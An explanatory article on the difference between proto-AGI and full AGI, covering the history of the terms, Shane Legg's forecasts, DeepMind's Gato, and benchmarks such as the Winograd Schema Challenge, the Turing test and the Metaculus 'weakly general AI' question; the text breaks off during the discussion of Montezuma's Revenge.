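# Proto-AGI and full AGI: whether partly general AI can arrive first, and how to tell the two apart

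## What proto-AGI and full AGI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive abilities. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which performs well in one field but cannot carry its skill to others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow because it cannot write a letter or plan a journey. A proto-AGI is in between, with abilities in many fields but serious gaps.

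In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast a proto-AGI, which he defined in his own way. The open question then was whether partly general systems would come at all. By 2026 the question is whether systems already in daily use are proto-AGIs or more than that, and what they still lack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. The day after the release, Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) classed the model as "Proto-AGI", because the public evidence did not yet show dependable human-level ability in all real-life situations, or open-ended invention.

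### Where the two terms come from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that a country with fully automated weapons production could outbuild a rival so quickly that each side would feel pressure to move first. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition in full. The definition covers machines that equal or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a person's place in "any phase of industrial or military operations".

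The name spread by another route. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview. "Strong AI" was no better, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of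 Gubrud's paper.

The book's definition dropped the comparison with the brain. It described AGIs as systems that have a fair degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Goertzel still had doubts about the word "general", writing that no real intelligence is totally general and that every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. If so, generality comes in degrees, and we should expect some systems to be far more general than AlphaFold but less general than a person.

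The term "proto-AGI" was in use by 2012. Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) used it in their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of that year's AGI conference in Oxford. They mentioned a host of papers on "practical proto-AGI software systems and architectures", alongside others on the mathematical theory of AGI. They did not define the term, but the contrast with theory suggests that they meant working prototypes, perhaps programs like Bach's own MicroPsi 2, which also appears in the volume. In that sense, a program could be a proto-AGI because of what its builders hoped it would become, even if it could do very little so far.

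Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used the word differently in December 2025. On *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, Hannah Fry asked him which current models came closest to his vision of AGI. Hassabis named Gemini 3, the company's main language model; Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that runs on Gemini; Genie, which generates virtual worlds that a user can move through; and SIMA, which acts inside such worlds. He said these projects would eventually have to converge "into one big model", and that this "might start becoming a candidate for Proto-AGI". In this usage, the label depends on how much a single system can do. His wording implies that Gemini 3 alone did not yet qualify, so his standard seems higher than Bauschard's, although they were judging different models nine months apart.

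Proto-AGI has no agreed definition. Here it means one system with some reasoning, common sense and ability to learn new tasks across many fields, but with gaps that a capable person does not have. A collection of separate specialist programs does not qualify. "Some" is a deliberately low bar. A system without the gaps would be a full AGI.

### How present-day systems work

Most of the systems in dispute have a large language model at their core. Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, they train the model on trillions of tokens of text, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows more probable.

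A model trained on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word learns a good deal about the world along with grammar. To finish a sentence about why a bridge collapsed, for example, it helps to know something about bridges. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made this case to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. On this view, language is a special task because a system that masters it can then take on an open-ended range of others.

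In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example answers and rewards for good answers, until the model follows instructions and works through hard problems in steps. The weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use new information from a user as long as that text remains in its input, but the conversation does not change the weights.

A model becomes an agent when it works towards a goal by repeatedly receiving an observation, choosing an action and receiving the result. SIMA does this in commercial video games, where a player can give it tasks in ordinary language. The harness is the software that makes this loop possible by giving the model its observations, storing its notes and carrying out the actions it chooses.

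The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player has to work out. According to the AGI Society, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a version that preserved its reasoning between requests. It is unclear which figure describes the model's own ability. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a model with what its harness adds is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a test of the bare model would not show how the product performs in use.

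ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Their questions and answers can leak into the text that developers train on, and a high score may then reflect little more than memory. The best systems can also score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which is known as saturation.

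A score also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want those people to have the same instructions and tools as the machine. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The choice of group matters because a system that beats most school leavers at physics problems may do worse than nearly every physicist, and a headline could describe either comparison as "human level".

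### Four abilities in dispute

Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions from what one already knows. For example, if a shop shuts at six, the walk takes half an hour and it is now twenty to six, there is no point in setting out. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without being told, such as that a full cup will tip over on a cushion. Hassabis thinks language models have absorbed more of this knowledge than anyone expected, but that much of how things move and fit together in space is hard to put into words and seldom appears in text. This is one reason Google DeepMind works on world models, which are systems like Genie that learn the mechanics of a scene well enough to generate it.

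Adaptive learning and continual learning are easy to confuse. Adaptive learning is working out how to do an unfamiliar task from a few examples or a little experience, as when somebody picks up a card game after watching two hands. Continual learning is keeping what one learns on the job and building on it without losing older skills. For example, a new cook might learn all the regulars' orders over a few months and still be able to make every dish from cookery school.

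A model with fixed weights might learn the card game in one conversation and retain none of it the next day, unless the harness saved notes. Hassabis said in the same podcast that today's systems don't keep learning after they are deployed, and called this a "critical missing piece" on the way to AGI.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

People who argue about whether a system is AGI often mean different things by the word. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this an "illusion of consensus". They list eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do and whether it can do tasks absent from its training. They recommend that researchers give up AGI as a guiding goal and pursue several specific goals instead. One can agree that the word is used inconsistently without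 accepting that recommendation, because much of the disagreement about where proto-AGI ends is about breadth, level and learning.

Breadth requires that no ability be missing. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Strength elsewhere does not make up for such a weakness, so a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it, counts against a system on this criterion. In December 2025, Hassabis gave the example of models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but made trivial mistakes on logic problems, whereas an AGI should be consistent across tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly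 calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

Defining general intelligence by breadth is difficult because someone has to choose which abilities to include. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant in machines. People also have gaps in their abilities, and nobody concludes that a person lacks general intelligence because they have a poor sense of direction.

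Level is how well a system must perform, and it is independent of breadth. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas sets the level very low, and so holds that AGI arrived with those early models. Legg's "minimal AGI" must do what people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and others require the performance of the best experts. No human is an expert in everything, so a system that met the expert standard in every field would already have surpassed every individual alive. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point. Still, the choice of level determines whether many systems count as AGI, so a claim that leaves it out is hard to check.

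A system can also be judged by whether it can learn what it cannot yet do, rather than by what it can do now. This criterion goes back to the clause about new problems in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition. An adult's inability to drive matters little because the adult could learn by taking lessons. A machine's gaps might matter as little if it could close them itself, but they might disqualify it as AGI if its developers had to train a new version to close them.

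People who favour this criterion disagree about how demanding it should be. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the editors of the 2012 proceedings, objects to how much the models have to read. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn better.

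A system can be a full AGI by one of the three criteria and a proto-AGI by another. Suppose a model equals a typical adult at every task on an agreed list but retains nothing new after its release. It is a full AGI by breadth, and also by level if the typical adult is the standard. It is a proto-AGI by learning, and will remain one however high its scores go. The reverse case is a system that knows little at first but can master any job in a month. It would fail most benchmarks on its first day, but it would have a better claim to be general than the first model.

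## Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI, and the Gato model of 2022

On December 31, 2011, Legg added a forecast to his yearly blog post on predictions. He expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", or by the end of 2019. The system would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, essentially all of them learned rather than programmed in. It would solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones.

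Legg's test for a proto-AGI requires hearing and movement but does not explicitly require common sense. A chatbot that reasons well about physics but cannot hear or move anything would therefore fail the test, though many people would call it a proto-AGI.

### Legg's curve for human-level AGI

The same post repeated Legg's older forecast for human-level AGI, which assumed that nothing as drastic as a nuclear war got in the way. The forecast was a log-normal distribution with a mode (the single most likely date) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean was later because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up. Legg had been naming 2025 for a decade when he tried to be more precise in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*.

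Legg based his forecast on computing and neuroscience. The fastest supercomputers were on course to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 (one reached that speed in 2022) and 10^20 before 2030. Legg concluded that hardware was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. Leading neuroscientists told him they had a pretty good idea of how the brain learns from reward. They understood the cortex much less well, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

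In that post he also gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that to be so confident, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but admitted they were probably a biased sample. His date was ordinary among AGI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a correction to a collection of published predictions, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. This doesn't answer Shulman's objection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

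The mode and mean determine Legg's whole curve. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The mode is exp(μ − σ²), the median is exp(μ) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Legg did not say when the wait begins, but if it begins at the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16. Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37. The median is therefore 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.

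On this curve, human-level AGI had an even chance of arriving by about December 2026, but only about a 5% chance by the end of 2019. So Legg thought of the proto-AGI as a separate and much earlier event.

Legg sounded less certain in an interview the same year. Asked for the years by which he would put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, he replied 2018, 2028 and 2050. Counted from the end of 2011, these are waits of 6, 16 and 38 years. The longest wait is 2.4 times the middle one, whereas on the log-normal curve the 90% date is only 1.6 times as far off as the median. To fit the three dates, σ would have to be about 0.7, nearly twice the curve's value. The two forecasts differ most at the extremes. The interview answers give a 10% chance of arrival before 2018 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, while the curve gives less than 1% to each.

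Legg gave the three dates in answer to a direct question about his uncertainty, so even though they look like round numbers chosen by feel, the narrow curve probably makes him look more confident than he was. His central date has hardly moved. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he still expected AGI around 2028, and he later gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by that year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

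### The 2012 roadmap

Legg listed abilities but no tests for them. Adams, Arel and colleagues proposed several tests in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The paper grew out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee, and its twelve co-authors included Bach and Goertzel.

Their example of narrow AI was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. To use it in insurance, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, which the paper compares to doing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. They took their goal for human-level AI from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wanted a general-purpose system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay.

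Adams and colleagues placed their milestones between these two points, using the stages of child development as a guide. One was to learn a wide range of video games using only the picture, sound and controller, including games the developers had never seen. Another was a real or virtual preschool, where a robot or virtual character would play with blocks and talk to its teachers. A system might also work through the primary-school reading curriculum and sit the children's tests, or watch a film and retell it in words. Further on, it would join a real high-school class as a virtual student, and examiners would assess both its marks and how it got on with classmates. The most physical milestone was to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted a robot would ever do.

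The roadmap prescribed no order, because research groups were approaching the same abilities from different directions. It also let a group use a stand-in for a missing ability, such as sight, while it worked on others. By the paper's loose measure of progress, a system that did well on half of the competency areas in several scenarios would justify a claim of "very substantial progress", and one that did well on 90% would be almost there. The paper had no name for the systems in between, but they are roughly what Legg meant by proto-AGI. When asked in his 2011 interview for a sign that human-level AI was within five years, Legg described something similar to the video-game milestone, a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one to another.

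Adams and colleagues also saw that a developer could pass a long list of tests without building anything general, by writing a narrow program for each task and adding a "big switch statement" to pick the right one. They did not rule out that human intelligence works this way, but they wanted broad families of tasks, in surroundings not fixed in advance, to discourage the approach. Ten years later, critics of Gato said DeepMind had built something like this.

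### How Gato works

On May 12, 2022, DeepMind (2022) announced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. Like them, it predicts the next token in a sequence, but its tokens can represent images and actions as well as text.

DeepMind's researchers gave each text token a number. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them in row by row. Button presses in a game are already whole numbers. Joint positions and motor forces vary continuously, so the researchers compressed each reading into a fixed range, divided the range into 1,024 steps and numbered the steps. One moment of robot control became a sequence of image squares, then joint readings, then commands to the arm, followed by the same sequence for the next moment.

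Gato learned mainly by imitation. Much of its data came from recordings of other AI agents, many of which had each mastered a single task by trial and error. In training, Gato predicted the text and actions in these recordings, but not the images. In use, a program converts Gato's predicted action tokens into button presses or motor commands and adds the result to the sequence, then the loop repeats. Gato can take in only the latest 1,024 tokens, which cover a short stretch of experience because a single image uses dozens of them.

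The largest version of Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, has 175 billion. DeepMind kept Gato small mainly because a larger model would have reacted too slowly to control the robot arm, according to *Deepmind*, The Decoder's article on the release.

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, most of them games and simulated control problems. It scored the control tasks on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for an expert, usually the agent that Gato had learned from. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three-quarters of the total. It was rarely the best system at any task. According to The Decoder, other programs were better at writing, playing Atari and controlling robot arms, but Gato could do a bit of everything. Learning one task also did not make it lose its skill at another, which O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*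 considered the notable achievement.

Those scores are for tasks Gato had trained on. To test it on new ones, the researchers held back four: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, an assembly job for a simulated robot arm, gathering apples in a three-dimensional maze, and the Atari game *Boxing*. They would have preferred to put a few demonstrations into Gato's input and let it work out the rest, but the demonstrations were too long for its 1,024 tokens, so they fine-tuned the model, adjusting its weights on a limited number of demonstrations. The fine-tuned Gato beat models trained specifically for the task in three of the four cases, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The exception was *Boxing*, perhaps because Atari screens look so unlike the rest of the training data.

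### Gato against Legg's conditions

Gato meets the vision condition, since it describes photographs and plays games from the screen, and it meets the movement condition with both physical and simulated arms. It meets the language condition only because Legg required so little. It could hold a simple conversation, but its answers were often shallow or wrong, and in one published exchange it named Marseille as the capital of France. As for learning, DeepMind designed the scheme for turning data into tokens, but Gato learned its skills from examples.

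People who look back at Legg's 2011 forecast have often said that Gato fulfilled it, but Gato lacked one of the abilities on his list, which was processing sound. DeepMind gave it images, text, joint readings and button presses but no audio, so it could not hear speech or any other sound. The omission may not matter much, because sound can be split into tokens as easily as images can. But Legg forecast a system that had the ability, and it would be generous to credit Gato with it because its developers could have added it.

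Whether Gato can solve novel problems is harder to judge. Its old skills helped it learn new ones when it was fine-tuned on demonstrations, which is some evidence of generality. But somebody who could already do the task had to show Gato how, and engineers then had to change its weights, so this is not the same as solving an unfamiliar problem on its own. An early LessWrong discussion, *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, left it unclear whether Gato could learn a new task without examples of expert performance. Gato passes if "novel" includes a slightly different arrangement of a familiar task, but the published tests don't show that it can solve a new kind of problem.

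### Whether only scale remained

Two days after the announcement, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces his full thread. De Freitas argued that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data, and that solving these problems would deliver AGI. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, because large networks could create and manipulate symbols themselves.

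The press exaggerated this. The headline of the Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* described DeepMind itself as on the verge of human-level AI, although de Freitas had begun his thread with "My opinion". When a researcher asked him how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, he answered "Far still". Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI* quotes the exchange.

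De Freitas had some evidence for his view. DeepMind had trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and average performance rose with size. He could also cite the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that make good use of computing power have tended to overtake specialised ones. But three sizes is a small sample, and the improvement was in copying experts at tasks from the training data. A model could become very good at that without getting much better at working out a new task.

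De Freitas had been replying to an opinion piece by Tristan Greene of The Next Web, who compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that a person can play in 600 ways. This is the "big switch statement" again. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Gato's training helped it with three of the four new tasks, whereas storing 600 games does not help a console learn another. DeepLearning.AI drew the same distinction in its article. It was not very interested in a large network doing the work of 600 smaller ones, but found the signs of transfer fascinating. The transfer was limited, though, and *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey by researchers who build agents with real or simulated bodies, says that Gato did not yet benefit fully from having one framework for everything.

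The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, argued that despite scaling, Gato and other large models of the time still had the same basic fault, mixing moments of brilliance with complete incomprehension. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could paint an astronaut on a horse but struggled with a red cube on top of a blue one. Marcus thought researchers needed to borrow more from the study of the human mind, including the use of explicit symbols. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. But Shanahan also wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," so he was less dismissive than the first quotation suggests.

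Four years later, image generators can draw the two cubes with little trouble, so Marcus's example has held up less well than his general point. De Freitas's claim is hard to test because his list was so broad. "Smarter memory" might require only greater size, or it might require a new idea, and if new ideas count as scale, almost any advance would prove him right.

Later researchers mostly did not build a much larger Gato. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. It explained that training such agents from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so researchers had begun to build on models already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) did this with GEA, which handles robot manipulation, navigation, video games and on-screen controls. In a simulated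 task of picking up objects, GEA succeeded 83% of the time in new scenes. This partly supports de Freitas, since the underlying models owe a lot to scale, but that scale came from text and images rather than from more recordings of expert agents.

### Was the forecast right?

By the end of 2019, separate systems had learned all four of Legg's basic abilities. Networks could classify photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, and phones transcribed speech with learned models. OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, and its language model GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. Systems were weaker at solving novel problems. GPT-2 could attempt tasks it had not been trained for, such as translation, but did most of them badly.

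No one had combined these abilities in a single system, as Legg had forecast, so his forecast missed its date. One defence is that a determined team could have built such a system by 2019, but nobody was trying very hard. This is plausible, because the transformer dates from 2017 and the largest GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, was bigger than Gato. Legg may have judged the technology well without foreseeing what researchers would choose to do with it, but anyone who used his forecast to plan would still have been wrong.

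The earliest good candidate for a single system with all four abilities is the model in *Unified-IO 2* (December 2023), which, unlike Gato, can process audio. Its developers described it as the first autoregressive model, meaning one that produces its output piece by piece, to understand and generate images, text, audio and actions. They trained it from scratch, refined it on 120 datasets and reported strong results on more than 35 benchmarks, including tests of audio understanding and robotic manipulation.

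That makes Legg's forecast about four years early, if the model's benchmark results meet his condition on novel problems. They may not, because a good score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence that a system can solve an unfamiliar one. GEA's results in unseen scenes are better evidence, but handling a new room is not quite the same as solving a new problem, and GEA worked from images and text without sound. Someone who reads "novel" strictly would put the date later than 2023.

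## The forecasting question on "weakly general AI" and its test of common sense

Legg listed abilities without giving tests for them, so people can still argue about whether his forecast came true. A question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn scores for accuracy, has much more exact terms. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the site, set four conditions and asked when a single system would first meet them all. About 1,800 people have answered. In late October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast was September 3, 2027.

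### The four conditions

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original terms. Aguirre thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four conditions:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.
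- It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", by which Aguirre meant integrated enough to talk through its answer to an SAT or Winograd question, for instance, or to "verbally report its progress and identify objects during videogame play". He wanted to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add introspection as a fifth ability. Adams and colleagues had worried about the same kind of system, a "big switch statement", in 2012.

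A public demonstration would settle the question, and so would a confident, credible statement from a developer that its system meets the terms. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is then the date someone first described the system in public, even if the vote comes much later.

These terms are modest in breadth, level and learning. The four tasks are a small sample of what people can do, and the system has to perform only as well as an ordinary graduate or student. Only the game requires it to learn during the test.

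### How a Winograd schema works

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, on which a chatbot could do well by joking and changing the subject. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the rules in a 2012 paper. Each question is about which of two things a pronoun refers to, and changing one word in the sentence changes the answer.

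The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammatically, "it" could be the trophy or the suitcase, and either could be big. To work out which is meant, a reader has to picture someone trying to put the trophy in the suitcase. An object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too big or the container is too small, so "it" is the trophy. If we replace "big" with "small", the same reasoning gives the suitcase.

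The two versions differ by only one word, so a program that always picks "trophy" will get one right and the other wrong. Levesque and his co-authors also rejected sentences that gave the answer away, such as one in which some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant. A program can solve that without understanding the situation, because pills cannot be pregnant. With such questions removed, they expected that a machine would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing.

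For several years, programs did much worse than people on this kind of test. People scored about 92% on the original Winograd schema questions, while the best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

### How language models passed

In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had a language model calculate which sentence was more probable. A model that has learned enough from text should give "because the trophy is too big" a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too big". But a common noun makes any sentence more probable, so they also tried scoring only the words after the noun. This version picks the candidate c that maximises P(words after c | words up to and including c), and it worked better.

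Their models scored about 64%. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020, though nobody had programmed either with facts about luggage. One explanation is that predicting text had taught them how objects fit together. Another is that the questions contained patterns the people who wrote them had not noticed.

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built WinoGrande to deal with the second possibility. The usual version of the original challenge had only 273 questions, and some contained shortcuts. In one, lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, and a program can correctly choose "lions" just because that word often appears with "predators".

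Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new sentences in pairs. Other workers checked that the answers were clear and could not be guessed from word association alone. The researchers then filtered the questions automatically. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, trained many very simple classifiers on random portions of the collection, and tested them on the rest. They removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, because these probably contained giveaways. They repeated this until about 12,000 questions remained, and took the test questions from those.

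People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79%. But after training on WinoGrande, the same type of model scored 90% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. This suggests that the old questions were easier for machines than intended.

AI soon beat the new test too. In 2021 the Allen Institute's UNICORN, a model trained specifically on common-sense questions, scored 91%. General-purpose models took longer to reach Aguirre's threshold. GPT-3 scored 78% when given a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, still just below the threshold.

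The filter could remove only the giveaways that its simple classifiers detected. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that scoring each sentence separately also inflated the models' results. When they gave credit only for solving both sentences of a pair, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%, performance fell sharply. They concluded that much of the apparent progress came from training on similar questions.

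Davis and Morgenstern later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan, Gary Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that these machines had human common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped design the test, and they were admitting that they had been wrong to predict that only a system with common sense could pass. They were not simply raising the standard after a machine had met it, as critics may fairly be suspected of doing.

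### Later tests of common sense

Newer tests measure everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. In PIQA (2020), each question gives two ways of doing a household job, and the test-taker picks the one that would work. People scored 95%, while the best model at the time scored 77%. Language models have since closed most of that gap in English. Global PIQA (2025) extended the idea to more than 100 languages and varieties, with questions that often involve local food, tools and customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some languages with little written material.

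SimpleBench uses trick questions that require little specialist knowledge. In one, somebody puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question is how many whole cubes are left at the end. A test-taker may try to calculate the answer from the numbers given, but the ice has melted. Nine people averaged 84% on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42% when the test appeared in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% in November 2025. The remaining gap of eight points is weak evidence that present systems lack this kind of common sense, because the human sample is small and models have improved a lot since 2024.

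Video has been harder for AI models. IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, shows scenes in which objects behave normally and matching scenes in which something impossible happens, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People could nearly always tell which was which, but most of the models Meta tested did little better than guessing. These results fit Hassabis's view that text leaves out much of how things move, although they predate the models of 2026.

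A system could therefore meet Aguirre's common-sense condition without having the common sense that our definition of proto-AGI requires. The condition covers one kind of sentence puzzle, and the video tests suggest that a model could solve nearly all such puzzles and still fail to notice that a ball had disappeared.

### The Turing test and the SAT

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a May 2023 LessWrong essay, ranks the Turing test as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing it. The Loebner Prize finals had four judges, and each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes in each round. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. None ever did, and Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, did not come close.

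The essay noted that even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes lose by chance. If each of four judges could only guess, the probability that at least two would be wrong is 1 − (1/2)⁴ − 4(1/2)⁴ = 11/16, or 69%. It is therefore unclear what Aguirre meant by "reliably".

The main evidence that AI has passed a Turing test comes from a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that persona. Steve Worswick, Mitsuku's creator, had similarly noticed that a program has to hide some of its knowledge to win, because knowing the exact population of Norway is useful but does not seem human.

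If GPT-4.5 fooled judges in a Loebner final at the same 73% rate as in San Diego, it would fool at least two of the four about 94% of the time. But a trader on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, pointed out that the San Diego conversations lasted only five minutes. Expert judges with 25 minutes would probably catch it more often.

The organisers last held the Loebner Prize in 2019, so nobody can now settle the matter by entering it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The Metaculus community put the chance at 60% on *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* before forecasting closed.

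The SAT condition is the least controversial. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 in mathematics, well above the 600 in Aguirre's example. The original terms also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, which an outsider could hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet. The 2026 version of the Metaculus question no longer included that limit.

### Why the game remains

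In early 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. This now common view is generous, because GPT-3 scored below 90% on both the original Winograd questions and WinoGrande, and because Mollick's list uses three different models, while Aguirre required one. The use of different models probably matters less now, since later models are better than all three at most things.

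In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground temple full of traps and locked doors. To earn the first points, a beginner has to climb down ladders, use a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A program that learns by pressing buttons at random and repeating whatever scores points will almost never get that far, so it has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero on the game.

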